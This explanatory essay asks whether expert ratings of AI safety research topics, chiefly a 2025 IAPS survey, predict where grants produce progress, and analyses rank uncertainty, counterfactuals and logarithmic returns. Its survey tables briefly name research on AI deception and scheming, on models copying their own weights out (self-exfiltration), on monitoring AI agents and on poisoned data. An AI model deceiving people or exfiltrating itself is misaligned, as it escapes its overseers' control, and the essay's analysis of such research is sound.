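# Do expert ratings of AI safety research predict where funding produces progress?

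## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure, or the pursuit of aims that nobody intended. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for much of this work through grants. A foundation with $10 million to spend over two years can consult ranked lists in which specialists have scored dozens of research topics, and fund the highest-rated ones first. But it has no record of whether money spent on highly rated topics has produced more progress than money spent elsewhere.

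Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $400 million by itself, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient supplied the 2025 figure privately to the guide's author, a former employee, and it is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Funding may grow much further. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, but one per cent of it would roughly match what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

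Funders also report a shortage of staff who can judge proposals. A ready-made ranking appeals to them because it condenses many specialists' opinions into something one programme officer can act on.

### Who makes the lists, and for whom

Research institutes produce the most explicit rankings. The best known comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 105 topics, or "sub-areas", from 53 specialists to reduce uncertainty about which research lowers risk most per extra dollar. In a web summary, also titled *Expert Survey*, IAPS recommends that Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation consider directly funding the most promising areas.

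A newer list covers AI security, which overlaps with safety. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked projects using importance ratings from a workshop of 14 experts and effort ratings from seven others. The work came from RAND, a policy research organisation, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The paper discloses that several recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, so RAND had reviewers without a financial stake check the work.

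Some priority documents do not rank research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of risks with 272 experts, who answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers. A funder who knows which risk is most serious still may not know which research would reduce it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research directions, but O'Brien and colleagues note that it does not try to rank them.

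Funders also write lists, usually as invitations to apply. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 call from Open Philanthropy that named 21 areas and set aside $40 million for them. These lists affect research before anyone reviews a proposal, because applicants shape their plans to fit them. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) sets out directions the company finds promising and invites proposals outside them. The British government also funds research through the Alignment Project, run by its AI Security Institute. The project has over £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and made its first grants to 60 projects in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition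 to safeguard AI development*.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely funders follow any ranking. 80,000 Hours says AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants, and use numerical estimates only for smaller parts of a decision. If this is accurate, a published score is one influence among several. That makes it harder to credit or blame a ranking for what the money achieved, since a ranking that nobody followed had no effect on the outcome.

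### Agreement, importance and return

A ranked list can support three different claims, and readers easily slide from one to another:

- **Agreement:** experts who rate the topics independently give similar answers.
- **Importance:** the topics at the top are the ones that matter most for preventing harm.
- **Return:** money spent according to the ranking yields more progress than the same money spent otherwise.

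The question here is only whether the claim about return is true. Agreement among specialists does not establish this, because people who read the same papers and attend the same workshops can share a mistake. Nor does a problem's importance, since $10 million may be too little to make progress on a very important problem, while a modest but useful tool may cost very little to build.

The data from Gekker and colleagues show how much the three can differ. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. To calculate cost-effectiveness, they divided average importance by average effort multiplied by the number of existing efforts plus one. Four of their areas appear below. Disagreement is the standard deviation (the typical distance of a rating from the average) on the original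 five-point scale.

| Area in Gekker and colleagues | Disagreement | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 0.52 | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| National AI deterrence strategy | 1.12 | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 1.10 | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Hub for AI security resources | 1.06 | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Confidential computing, which protects data and model files inside sealed hardware while a computer is using them, drew the closest agreement of the 20 areas with published scores. It came fourth on importance and last of the 20 on cost-effectiveness. The deterrence strategy led on importance despite considerable disagreement. The resource hub had the lowest importance of the 20 and the best cost-effectiveness, because it would take little effort and had little competition. By the published scores only the auditing protocols belong in both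 top tens. (The paper's text counts two such areas, but the other, a risk framework for AI agents, comes eleventh on importance in the paper's own tables.)

These cost-effectiveness figures combine two sets of opinions with a count of existing projects. Nobody has yet compared them with what the projects delivered, so they are still not evidence of return. They do show that a funder using the same panel's importance ratings can choose quite different work if it also considers cost.

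The claim about return also has to specify what "otherwise" means. Without ratings, a foundation could choose topics at random, spread its money evenly, or let an experienced grantmaker fund the most capable people whatever their topic. Funding by ranking might bring a higher return than choosing at random but a lower one than relying on the grantmaker. A funder who hears that ratings "work" should therefore ask which alternative they were compared with.

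### Predictive validity and correlation

Predictive validity is how closely a score given beforehand matches the outcome it is meant to predict. A university entrance exam has high predictive validity if applicants with better marks later earn better degrees. For AI safety topics, the score would be a rating recorded before the topics were funded, and the outcome would be a measure of later progress, which is much harder to define than a degree result.

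The usual summary of such a match is the correlation coefficient, r. To calculate it, one expresses each topic's rating as a distance from the average rating, counted in standard deviations, and does the same for its later progress. One then multiplies the two numbers for each topic and averages the products:

r = (1/n) × Σ (z_rating × z_progress)

Here n is the number of topics, and each z is a distance from the average in standard deviations. The result, r, lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the points fall exactly on a rising line, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at −1 the points fall exactly on a falling line, so higher ratings go with less progress. For a topic rated one standard deviation above average, the best straight-line prediction is progress r standard deviations above average.

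The square of r is the share of the variation in outcomes that this line accounts for. If r is 0.3, for example, r squared is 0.09, so ratings account for 9 per cent of the variation in progress. If ratings and progress both follow bell curves, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen topics will then make more progress about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

A weak correlation between ratings and progress may still be useful. At r = 0.3, a funder who backed the top tenth of topics by rating could expect average progress about half a standard deviation above that of all topics, compared with about 1.8 standard deviations if the ratings predicted progress perfectly. A weak correlation can therefore justify consulting a ranking, but not much confidence in any one topic's position on it.

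### Marginal return and the counterfactual

Marginal return is the extra progress that an extra sum of money produces. It can differ a good deal from the average return on everything spent so far, and it often falls as funding rises. The forum post *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* gives an example. Its author works for FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, and ran the company's system on 18 proposals for AI safety funding. For Apart Research, a research organisation, the system estimated the chance that at least two outside safety groups would build on or cite its new work at 37 per cent with no donation, 47 per cent with $200,000 and 59 per cent with $820,000. By these estimates, the first $200,000 adds ten percentage points and the next $620,000 adds twelve, which is less than half as much per dollar.

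The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. In the same exercise, Timaeus, another research group, had a forecast 49 per cent chance of seeing two outside groups adopt or extend its methods if a donor met its full request of $589,000. If that donor gave nothing, the chance was 46 per cent, partly because other donors might step in. On this forecast the gift would add three percentage points, so even if the methods spread after a full grant, the grant may have made little difference. The numbers serve here as illustrations, since the questions close at the end of 2028 and nobody can yet say whether the forecasts are accurate.

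With real grants, people can disagree about what would have happened without the money. 80,000 Hours argues that many good projects would not find another funder, or would find one too late. It quotes a Coefficient officer on two researchers who left a major AI company to start an organisation with Coefficient's seed funding. Both had other job offers, and the officer thinks Coefficient would probably have lost the chance to fund them if it had decided more slowly. 80,000 Hours also concedes that a proposal may lack money because other funders had good reasons to refuse it. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says a shortage of staff usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. For a funder in that position, the alternative to a grant guided by a ranking may be no grant that year.

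Gekker and colleagues use a rule of thumb for this problem. Where three efforts already exist, they credit a new one with a quarter of the value, as though all four contributed equally. They adopted this rule because they had no information on what each effort could contribute, and it provides little information about a particular grant.

The counterfactual matters because ratings can track total progress and still mislead a funder. For example, researchers in a highly rated, well-funded topic might solve ten open problems in the next two years without a new grant and eleven with another $10 million. In a low-rated topic with few researchers, the same grant might raise the number from one to five. Ratings would then match total progress, eleven solutions against five, but the grant would add only one solution in the first topic and four in the second. Ratings may also help create this match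 if they draw money and talent to the top-rated topics and those topics advance as a result.

### From judgement to progress

Several steps separate an expert's opinion from a safer AI system, and a ranking can go wrong at each. The expert has to judge a topic's importance and prospects, possibly with a bias towards or against their own field. A survey team then has to combine a handful of judgements into a score that reflects what additional money could do and that would be similar with other qualified raters. The funder has to use the score to award grants to particular people with particular plans, which requires further judgement from reviewers. The researchers have to get results, which often neither they nor their colleagues could foresee. Finally, someone has to show that the results are progress and that the grant caused some of it. If projects within a topic differ more than topics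 do, even a perfect ranking of topics will improve a funder's results only slightly.

As of October 2026, no published study was known to follow AI safety ratings along this whole path and compare them with the outcomes of funded work. A foundation may have made such a comparison without publishing it. A comparison for the IAPS ranking would still be early, because O'Brien and colleagues asked what an additional $10 million could achieve over the following two years. They collected answers between December 2024 and March 2025, so that period ends between December 2026 and March 2027. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from other fields, where funders have scored proposals and researchers have forecast results for long enough to compare them with what happened.

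## How the 2025 expert survey produced its ranking

O'Brien and colleagues drew the list of research topics for the IAPS ranking largely from *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 review by Usman Anwar and colleagues. (Large language models, or LLMs, are the systems behind chatbots.) O'Brien's team divided the field into 20 categories and 105 sub-areas, and wrote a short description of each. About 15 specialists commented on the draft in October and November 2024, and a small group tested the questionnaire in December. The team made the final choice of topics and acknowledges that this may have introduced bias. They included only technical work on AI models and their immediate surroundings, so the list leaves out research on policy and on how society uses AI. Respondents later suggested 16 directions that were missing.

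### Who rated what

The survey team invited 515 researchers, mostly people whose papers it had used as examples of the sub-areas, so many respondents could rate their own field. The team contacted 470 of them on 21 December 2024 and another 45 in February 2025, after seeing which categories had drawn few answers. By 4 March, 53 people had rated at least one sub-area, fewer than the team had aimed for. Ten of them skipped the questions about themselves. Of the other 43, 84 per cent worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and 7 per cent in public policy or governance.

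Respondents picked one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the sub-areas within them, skipping any they did not know. Each category took about ten minutes. This spared people from guessing about unfamiliar fields, but it also meant that different small groups rated different parts of the list. The published scores are not corrected for how strict or generous raters were, so if robustness specialists rate more strictly than evaluation specialists, evaluation topics will rank higher for that reason alone.

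O'Brien and colleagues count it among their main findings that all six sub-areas on interactions between several AI agents reached the top 30. In the full results, all six are in the top 18. Each received four to seven ratings per statement, and respondents worked through one category at a time, so most of those ratings probably came from the same few people. The six high places are therefore closer to one small group's favourable opinion than to six separate findings.

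### The two statements

For each sub-area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), or answered "don't know". Each statement had the form "if X has happened, then Y will result".

| Part of the statement | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Supposition | "Resolving the core challenges of this sub-area and implementing the resulting solutions" | "An additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" |
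| Claimed result | "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI | "would lead to significant, measurable advancements in addressing this sub-area's underlying challenges" |
| Threshold | Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact | None for "significant" |

Respondents rate the importance statement on the assumption that researchers have solved the problem and developers use the solution, so they can strongly agree with it even if they expect nobody to solve the problem. The tractability statement requires only advances, so a sub-area could score 5 on both even if $10 million would leave its core problem unsolved. The scale also measures agreement, not the size of an effect. Someone who expects a solution to halve the risk and someone who expects it to cut the risk by a tenth may both tick "strongly agree" if both consider the reduction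 significant.

The survey averaged the importance and tractability ratings for each statement, then multiplied the two averages to get the promise score. Evaluations of deception, for example, averaged 4.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, which gives 20.19 out of 25. The survey used multiplication on the reasoning that an area must do well on both counts to deserve priority, but that choice is open to dispute.

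### The 29 areas without a score

O'Brien and colleagues did not score sub-areas that received two or fewer ratings on either statement. This excluded 29 of the 105 sub-areas, including all those in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than LLMs, such as robots. Of the other five excluded sub-areas, four concern how LLMs learn and reason, and one concerns evaluating a model's ability to do AI research.

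The fairness topics are missing from the ranking because few respondents rated them, not because they scored low. The authors suggest that the many machine learning academics in the sample may have favoured topics popular in their own field. Auditing mechanisms were also left out, along with the rest of the accountability category, yet the related topic of auditing protocols scored well on both importance and cost-effectiveness in the security ranking by Gekker and colleagues. A funder who used only the IAPS list would have no reason to consider auditing mechanisms.

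### What the respondents favoured

The exclusions left 76 sub-areas with a score. The table gives the five highest and the five lowest.

| Rank | Sub-area | Promise score | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
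| 3 | Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 72 | Control theory applications in AI safety | 8.04 | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) |
| 73 | Model robustness and oracle protection | 8.00 | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) |
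| 74 | Double descent and overparameterization | 6.67 | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | 6.22 | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) |
| 76 | Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 4.67 | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) |

Researchers in the top-ranked area try to forecast which new abilities will appear as developers build larger models. The three kinds of evaluation in the top five test whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction, deceive or manipulate people, or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers in the fourth-ranked area build tools to track what LLM agents do. These agents are systems that complete multi-step tasks with little supervision. The three lowest-ranked areas all involve mathematical theory about how neural networks learn.

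Respondents also thought some problems were important but were less sure that $10 million would bring much progress on them. O'Brien and colleagues list nine sub-areas with an average importance rating of at least 4 and a much lower rating for expected progress.

| Sub-area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Gap | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 2.00 | 44 |
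| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 1.57 | 41 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 1.50 | 12 |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 1.25 | 58 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 1.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 1.14 | 23 |
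| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 1.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 1.00 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 0.78 | 47 |

Six of the nine are about security, such as preventing people from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or preventing the model from copying them elsewhere. The other three are about understanding how models reason, finding information a model has learned but leaves out of its answers, and using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones.

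The survey paper describes these areas as not tractable with $10 million over two years, and recommends larger and longer programmes for several of them. But only two of the nine average tractability ratings fall below 3, the neutral point, so on most of these topics the respondents leaned slightly towards thinking the money would help.

Gekker and colleagues' security panel reached a similar result for confidential computing, placing it high on importance and low on cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the panel's most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. The 2025 survey and the security project used different questions, but they are not wholly separate, because Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, gave feedback on the survey and is a co-author of the security project.

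### Where they agreed and where they split

O'Brien and colleagues measured agreement by averaging the variance of the ratings over the two statements. These are the five areas of closest agreement, followed by the five of widest disagreement.

| Sub-area | Importance variance (raters) | Tractability variance (raters) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting previously unmeasured or latent capabilities | 0.38 (16) | 0.20 (16) | 0.29 |
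| Multi-agent security | 0.29 (7) | 0.40 (6) | 0.34 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 0.55 (8) | 0.33 (7) | 0.44 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 0.44 (14) | 0.46 (15) | 0.45 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | 0.50 (9) | 0.44 (9) | 0.47 |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 1.95 (7) | 1.95 (7) | 1.95 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 1.30 (5) | 2.70 (5) | 2.00 |
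| Datacenter security | 2.14 (7) | 2.29 (7) | 2.21 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 2.95 (7) | 2.17 (6) | 2.56 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.63 (12) | 2.97 (12) | 2.80 |

Work on latent capabilities looks for harmful abilities that a model has but does not show in tests. Its 16 raters gave it a promise score of 18.59, sixth in the ranking. Only one set of whole-number ratings fits the published averages and variances. In that set, seven raters gave its importance a 5, eight gave it a 4 and one gave it a 3, and all 16 gave its tractability a 4 or 5.

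Work on verifiable architectures aims to design AI systems that engineers can mathematically prove are safe. The 12 raters disagreed sharply about its importance. Its average rating was 3.92, but that average and the variance are possible only if seven or eight raters gave it a 5 and three or four gave it a 1 or a 2. Its promise score of 13.06 ranks it 45th, between areas on which raters may simply have had moderate opinions. A funder who wants to make a few bold bets might care more about the disagreement over importance than about the average.

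### How easily a place can change

The top-ranked area's position depends on three importance ratings, all of them 5, and four tractability ratings. If one of the three importance ratings had been a 3, the average importance would have fallen to 4.33 and the promise score from 21.25 to 18.42, which would have put the area sixth. A 4 would have put it third. At least one person rated the area's tractability but not its importance. If that person had rated its importance a neutral 3, the promise score would have been 19.13, level with cyber evaluations.

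Small groups also make extreme scores more likely. One unusual rating moves an average of three much further than an average of 15, so areas with few raters tend to land at the top or bottom of a ranking even when they are no better or worse than others. The IAPS results fit this pattern. Thirteen of the 20 sub-areas in the top ten and bottom ten had only three or four importance ratings, compared with 16 of the 56 in between. Some of those areas may still deserve their places, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether an extreme score reflects strong expert opinion or chance in who rated the area.

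A standard error expresses this uncertainty as a number. It is roughly how far a score would typically move if other specialists of the same kind had answered. O'Brien and colleagues published no standard errors, but one can estimate them for the sub-areas whose variances they reported:

standard error ≈ √( T² × v_I / n_I + I² × v_T / n_T )

Here I and T are the average importance and tractability, v_I and v_T are the variances of the ratings, and n_I and n_T are the numbers of raters. For latent capabilities, the formula gives √(4.25² × 0.38/16 + 4.38² × 0.20/16), or about 0.8 points. For verifiable architectures, it gives √(3.33² × 2.63/12 + 3.92² × 2.97/12), or about 2.5 points.

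The formula assumes that raters answered independently and that a person's rating of an area's importance was unrelated to their rating of its tractability. The second assumption is doubtful, since people enthusiastic about an area may rate it higher on both. If the two ratings were perfectly correlated, the standard errors would be about 1.1 and 3.5. The calculation also treats the respondents as a random sample of specialists, although they volunteered.

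A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of a score. It runs from 17.0 to 20.2 for latent capabilities and from 8.2 to 18.0 for verifiable architectures. If every other score stayed the same, latent capabilities could rank anywhere from third to sixteenth, and verifiable architectures from eleventh to seventy-first. This rough calculation would be misleading for the area in first place, because its three importance ratings are identical and the formula would give their average a standard error of zero.

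*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) warns that exact ranks give false certainty and recommends a range of possible ranks for each item. In an example from *csranks* (2024), which describes software for computing such ranges, the United Kingdom's true place in a ranking of countries by mathematics scores could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. The top and bottom places in that ranking are the most secure, but in the IAPS ranking, most of the top and bottom places depend on very few ratings.

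In *Uncertainty in Ranking*, Rising (2021) derives a strict rule that, given an interval for each score, the data settle the order of two items only if their intervals do not overlap. The intervals for latent capabilities and verifiable architectures overlap slightly, between 17.0 and 18.0, so by this rule their order remains open. A direct comparison is less strict. Latent capabilities scored 5.5 points higher, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.6, which suggests that they would probably score higher with other raters too. But these two areas are 39 places apart. The order of the areas ranked 11th to 16th carries almost no information, because their scores all lie within 0.63 of a point. That is less than one standard error even for latent capabilities, which had more raters than any other area in the top 20.

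### Errors and mismatches in the paper

Multiplying the published averages reproduces the promise scores, apart from rounding. Some other figures are inconsistent. O'Brien and colleagues report 546 assessments by 53 people and an average of 5.2 per person, but 546 divided by 53 is about 10.3. Dividing by the 105 sub-areas gives 5.2, so they probably reported the average per sub-area by mistake. A typical respondent therefore influenced the scores of about ten sub-areas, not five. The response rate is also slightly off, since 53 of 515 is 10.3 per cent and the paper reports 10.6.

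The list of the 15 "most promising" areas does not follow the survey's stated rule, which was to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both statements. The list is instead the first 15 rows of the full ranking. It includes safety in multi-agent interactions, ranked 11th, which averaged 3.86 for tractability, and how LLMs reason, ranked 12th, which averaged 3.50. The area on LLM reasoning therefore appears both on this list and among the areas that are important but hard. Two areas that meet the rule are missing: communication and transparency between AI agents, ranked 16th, and pluralistic value alignment, ranked 19th, which tries to make AI systems accommodate people with different values. Applying the rule would also have produced 15 areas.

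Several details in the paper's text differ from its tables. Latent capabilities is seventh in one passage but sixth in the table, evaluation methodology is twelfth in the text but fourteenth in the table, and multi-agent security has a tractability of 4.14 in the text but 4.00 in the table. The text also describes ranks as out of 105, though only 76 areas had one. It names domain-specific evaluation as the only other category with all its sub-areas in the top 30, although one of its four sub-areas had too few ratings to receive a score. Some of these mismatches may be left over from an earlier draft. By January 2026, O'Brien and colleagues had not posted a corrected version of the May 2025 paper, which also appeared at the machine learning conference ICML under a slightly different title.

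The recommendations pose a more serious problem for funders. Both the paper and the web summary advise spending on "scalable oversight tools" within two years. In the survey, scalable oversight is a category of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check directly. Its highest-ranked sub-area, in which AI models debate each other before a human judge, came 32nd, and its lowest came 69th. The phrase may refer to tools for monitoring LLM-agents, which ranked fourth but belong to another category. A foundation that took the advice literally could fund work from the middle or bottom of the list.

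### What the authors claim for their results

O'Brien and colleagues warn that the small sample and uneven coverage limit confidence in the results, which "should be read as directional" and treated as "one piece of evidence among many". They add that the survey's wording disadvantages research that needs more than two years or more than $10 million. They also call the results a snapshot, noting that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had raised new safety questions since the survey closed.

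A directional reading of the ranking would compare broad groups of topics. The best-supported comparison is between the two categories with the most raters. The five sub-areas on the science of AI evaluation had 14 to 16 raters each and scored between 15.45 and 18.59. The six on theoretical foundations and provable safety had 10 to 12 raters each and scored between 8.04 and 13.06, so every evaluation topic scored higher than every theory topic. Different people rated the two categories, so part of the gap could come from stricter scoring by the theorists.

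Little outside evidence is available to check the ratings against. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* leaves the tractability of remedies to a future study. It does report more disagreement on subjects such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record to base a judgement on. Many of the IAPS respondents had to judge these same subjects when they rated importance.

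The paper's headline claims are stronger than its caveats support. It cites "strong expert consensus" for funding dangerous-capability evaluations, but only three or four respondents rated each of the evaluation areas for CBRN, deception and cyber risks, and none of these is among the five areas where raters agreed most closely. The paper also emphasizes that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This is unsurprising, because each respondent rated about ten sub-areas in fields they had chosen themselves.

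IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI*, a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the federal plan for AI research, already cites the survey as one of the institute's qualifications for recommending goals. One of the four goals it recommends is to evaluate, secure and support multi-agent systems, the survey category in which no sub-area had more than seven raters.

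## What a promise score leaves out about the return on funding

A funder choosing between research areas wants to know how much good one more dollar would do in each. That is hard to estimate directly, so writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, split the estimate into importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). The EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces the approach to Holden Karnofsky's work around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version in late 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. The promise score uses two of the framework's three terms, but multiplying those two does not give the return on funding.

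### How the three factors multiply to a return

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, defines the factors so that their product is the quantity a funder wants:

value per extra dollar = value per share of the problem solved × share solved per percentage increase in resources × percentage increase in resources per extra dollar

Wiebe (2019) notes in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* that value per dollar is the product of three terms: the value of solving each per cent of a problem, the percentage solved by each 1 per cent increase in resources, and the percentage increase in resources per dollar. Suppose solving a whole problem is worth $10 billion, so each per cent is worth $100 million. If a 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.1 per cent of the problem, that increase is worth $10 million. In an area that already receives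 $20 million, the increase costs $200,000 and returns $50 per dollar. In an area that receives $200 million, it costs $2 million and returns $5 per dollar.

This equation holds whatever the returns to funding look like. The forum post *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* compares it to the chain rule in calculus, which works for a curve of any shape. But a funder can conclude from an area's small size alone that money achieves more there only if the middle factor, the share of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources, stays roughly the same as an area grows. This is the case if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress.

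### Why research might have logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, begins with a single problem, such as building an economical fusion reactor, whose cost nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. He assumes that researchers solve the problem completely once they have spent a certain amount, and not at all before. Someone this uncertain might consider it as likely that the amount lies between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. If x is the lowest plausible cost and y the highest, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is:

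chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is $1 million and y is $10 billion, every doubling of spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $2 million to $4 million adds as much as going from $200 million to $400 million, at a hundredth of the cost.

If researchers have already spent z without success, the total cost must be more than z, and the chance of success from one more dollar becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)). Extra money therefore usually achieves less as past spending grows. Cotton-Barratt also considers starting from a Pareto distribution, which sets no upper limit on the cost. The chance of success from one more dollar is then proportional to 1/z.

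Cotton-Barratt argues in a companion post that returns should be similar for a whole research area, which usually contains many problems. He assumes that difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others. Under these assumptions, about as many problems cost around $10 million to solve as cost around $1 million. Solving the $10 million problems brings a similar total benefit but costs ten times as much. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each tenfold increase in spending buys roughly the same benefit.

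He also tested what happens if researchers cannot tell which problems are easy and work on all of them equally. In a spreadsheet model of 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, doubling total spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided the marginal return by 1.4. Exactly logarithmic returns would have divided it by two. With 200 problems, it was divided by 1.9, so the logarithmic rule was more accurate when difficulty varied more widely.

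Some historical evidence suggests that research has logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt credits the philosopher Nicholas Rescher with proposing such a law in 1978, and Rescher's chapter *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* appears in a 2009 collection of his work. Rescher observed that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while the resources they used grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises at a constant rate. American drug approvals show a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt concedes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation.

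### Objections to the logarithmic rule

One objection is that returns may fall more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors is an imperfect measure of progress. Still, many AI safety topics are only a few years old, and returns fall more slowly under a square-root rule than under a logarithmic one.

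Returns may also rise before they fall. A small area might need a laboratory, a shared dataset or enough trained people before extra money achieves much. 80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are possible at very small scales, and more likely within a single organisation than across a problem area. For problems with constant or increasing returns, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness with "leverage", according to the EA Forum. Leverage describes how existing work changes the cost-effectiveness of additional work, so it can count for or against a crowded area.

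Treating a problem's difficulty as fixed is itself a simplification. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. Only effort spent on good approaches can lead to success, at a rate that depends on the problem's difficulty. In this model, a long period without results could mean that the problem is hard or that people have been trying the wrong methods. A funder might want to leave a hard problem alone but pay for new approaches to a problem on which researchers have tried only poor ones.

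These disagreements affect how much weight to give existing spending. Suppose a $10 million grant could go to an area that has already received $100 million or to one that has received $2 million. If returns are logarithmic, the grant produces progress proportional to ln(110/100), or about 0.10, in the larger area and ln(12/2), or about 1.79, in the smaller one. The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. Its rows use different units, so only the ratios between the two areas can be compared across rows.

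| Assumed returns | $10 million added to $100 million | $10 million added to $2 million | Advantage of smaller area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.10 | 1.79 | 19 times |
| One unsolved problem costing at most $10 billion | 2.1% chance of success | 21% chance of success | 10 times |
| Square root of spending in millions | 0.49 | 2.05 | 4 times |
| Constant | 10 | 10 | None |

The single-problem ratio is lower than the logarithmic one because the $100 million already spent in the larger area has ruled out more of the possible costs, which makes success at the next doubling of spending more likely. None of the rows allows for start-up costs. If the smaller area has only a handful of researchers and no more can be hired within two years, its advantage could disappear.

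The calculation also treats the two areas as equally valuable and equally solvable. Under logarithmic returns, the grant should go to the larger area only if that area is about 19 times better on those two factors combined. That can happen, and 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect counts in a problem's favor only when others have neglected it for bad reasons.

### Why the two ratings do not multiply to a return

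The promise score cannot show differences as large as those in the table. The highest score in the IAPS ranking, 21.25, is less than five times the lowest, 4.67. A 4 ("agree") also doesn't indicate twice as much agreement as a 2 ("disagree"), because the numbers 1 to 5 only label five answers in order. If the survey had labelled the same answers 0 to 4, the 4 and the 2 would have been a 3 and a 1, and the ratio between them would have been three instead of two.

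The promise score multiplies average importance by average tractability, so an area's rank can depend on how the rating scale is numbered. On a scale of 1 to 5, the area on how LLMs reason averages 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, which gives it a score of 17.5 and puts it 12th. If the same answers are numbered 0 to 4, its score is 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.0, and it drops to 14th, behind work on validating interpretability methods and on evaluation methodology. Adding the two averages instead would lift it to joint ninth. The top eight areas stay in the top eight when the averages are added, so for them the choice between adding and multiplying matters less than the small number of raters.

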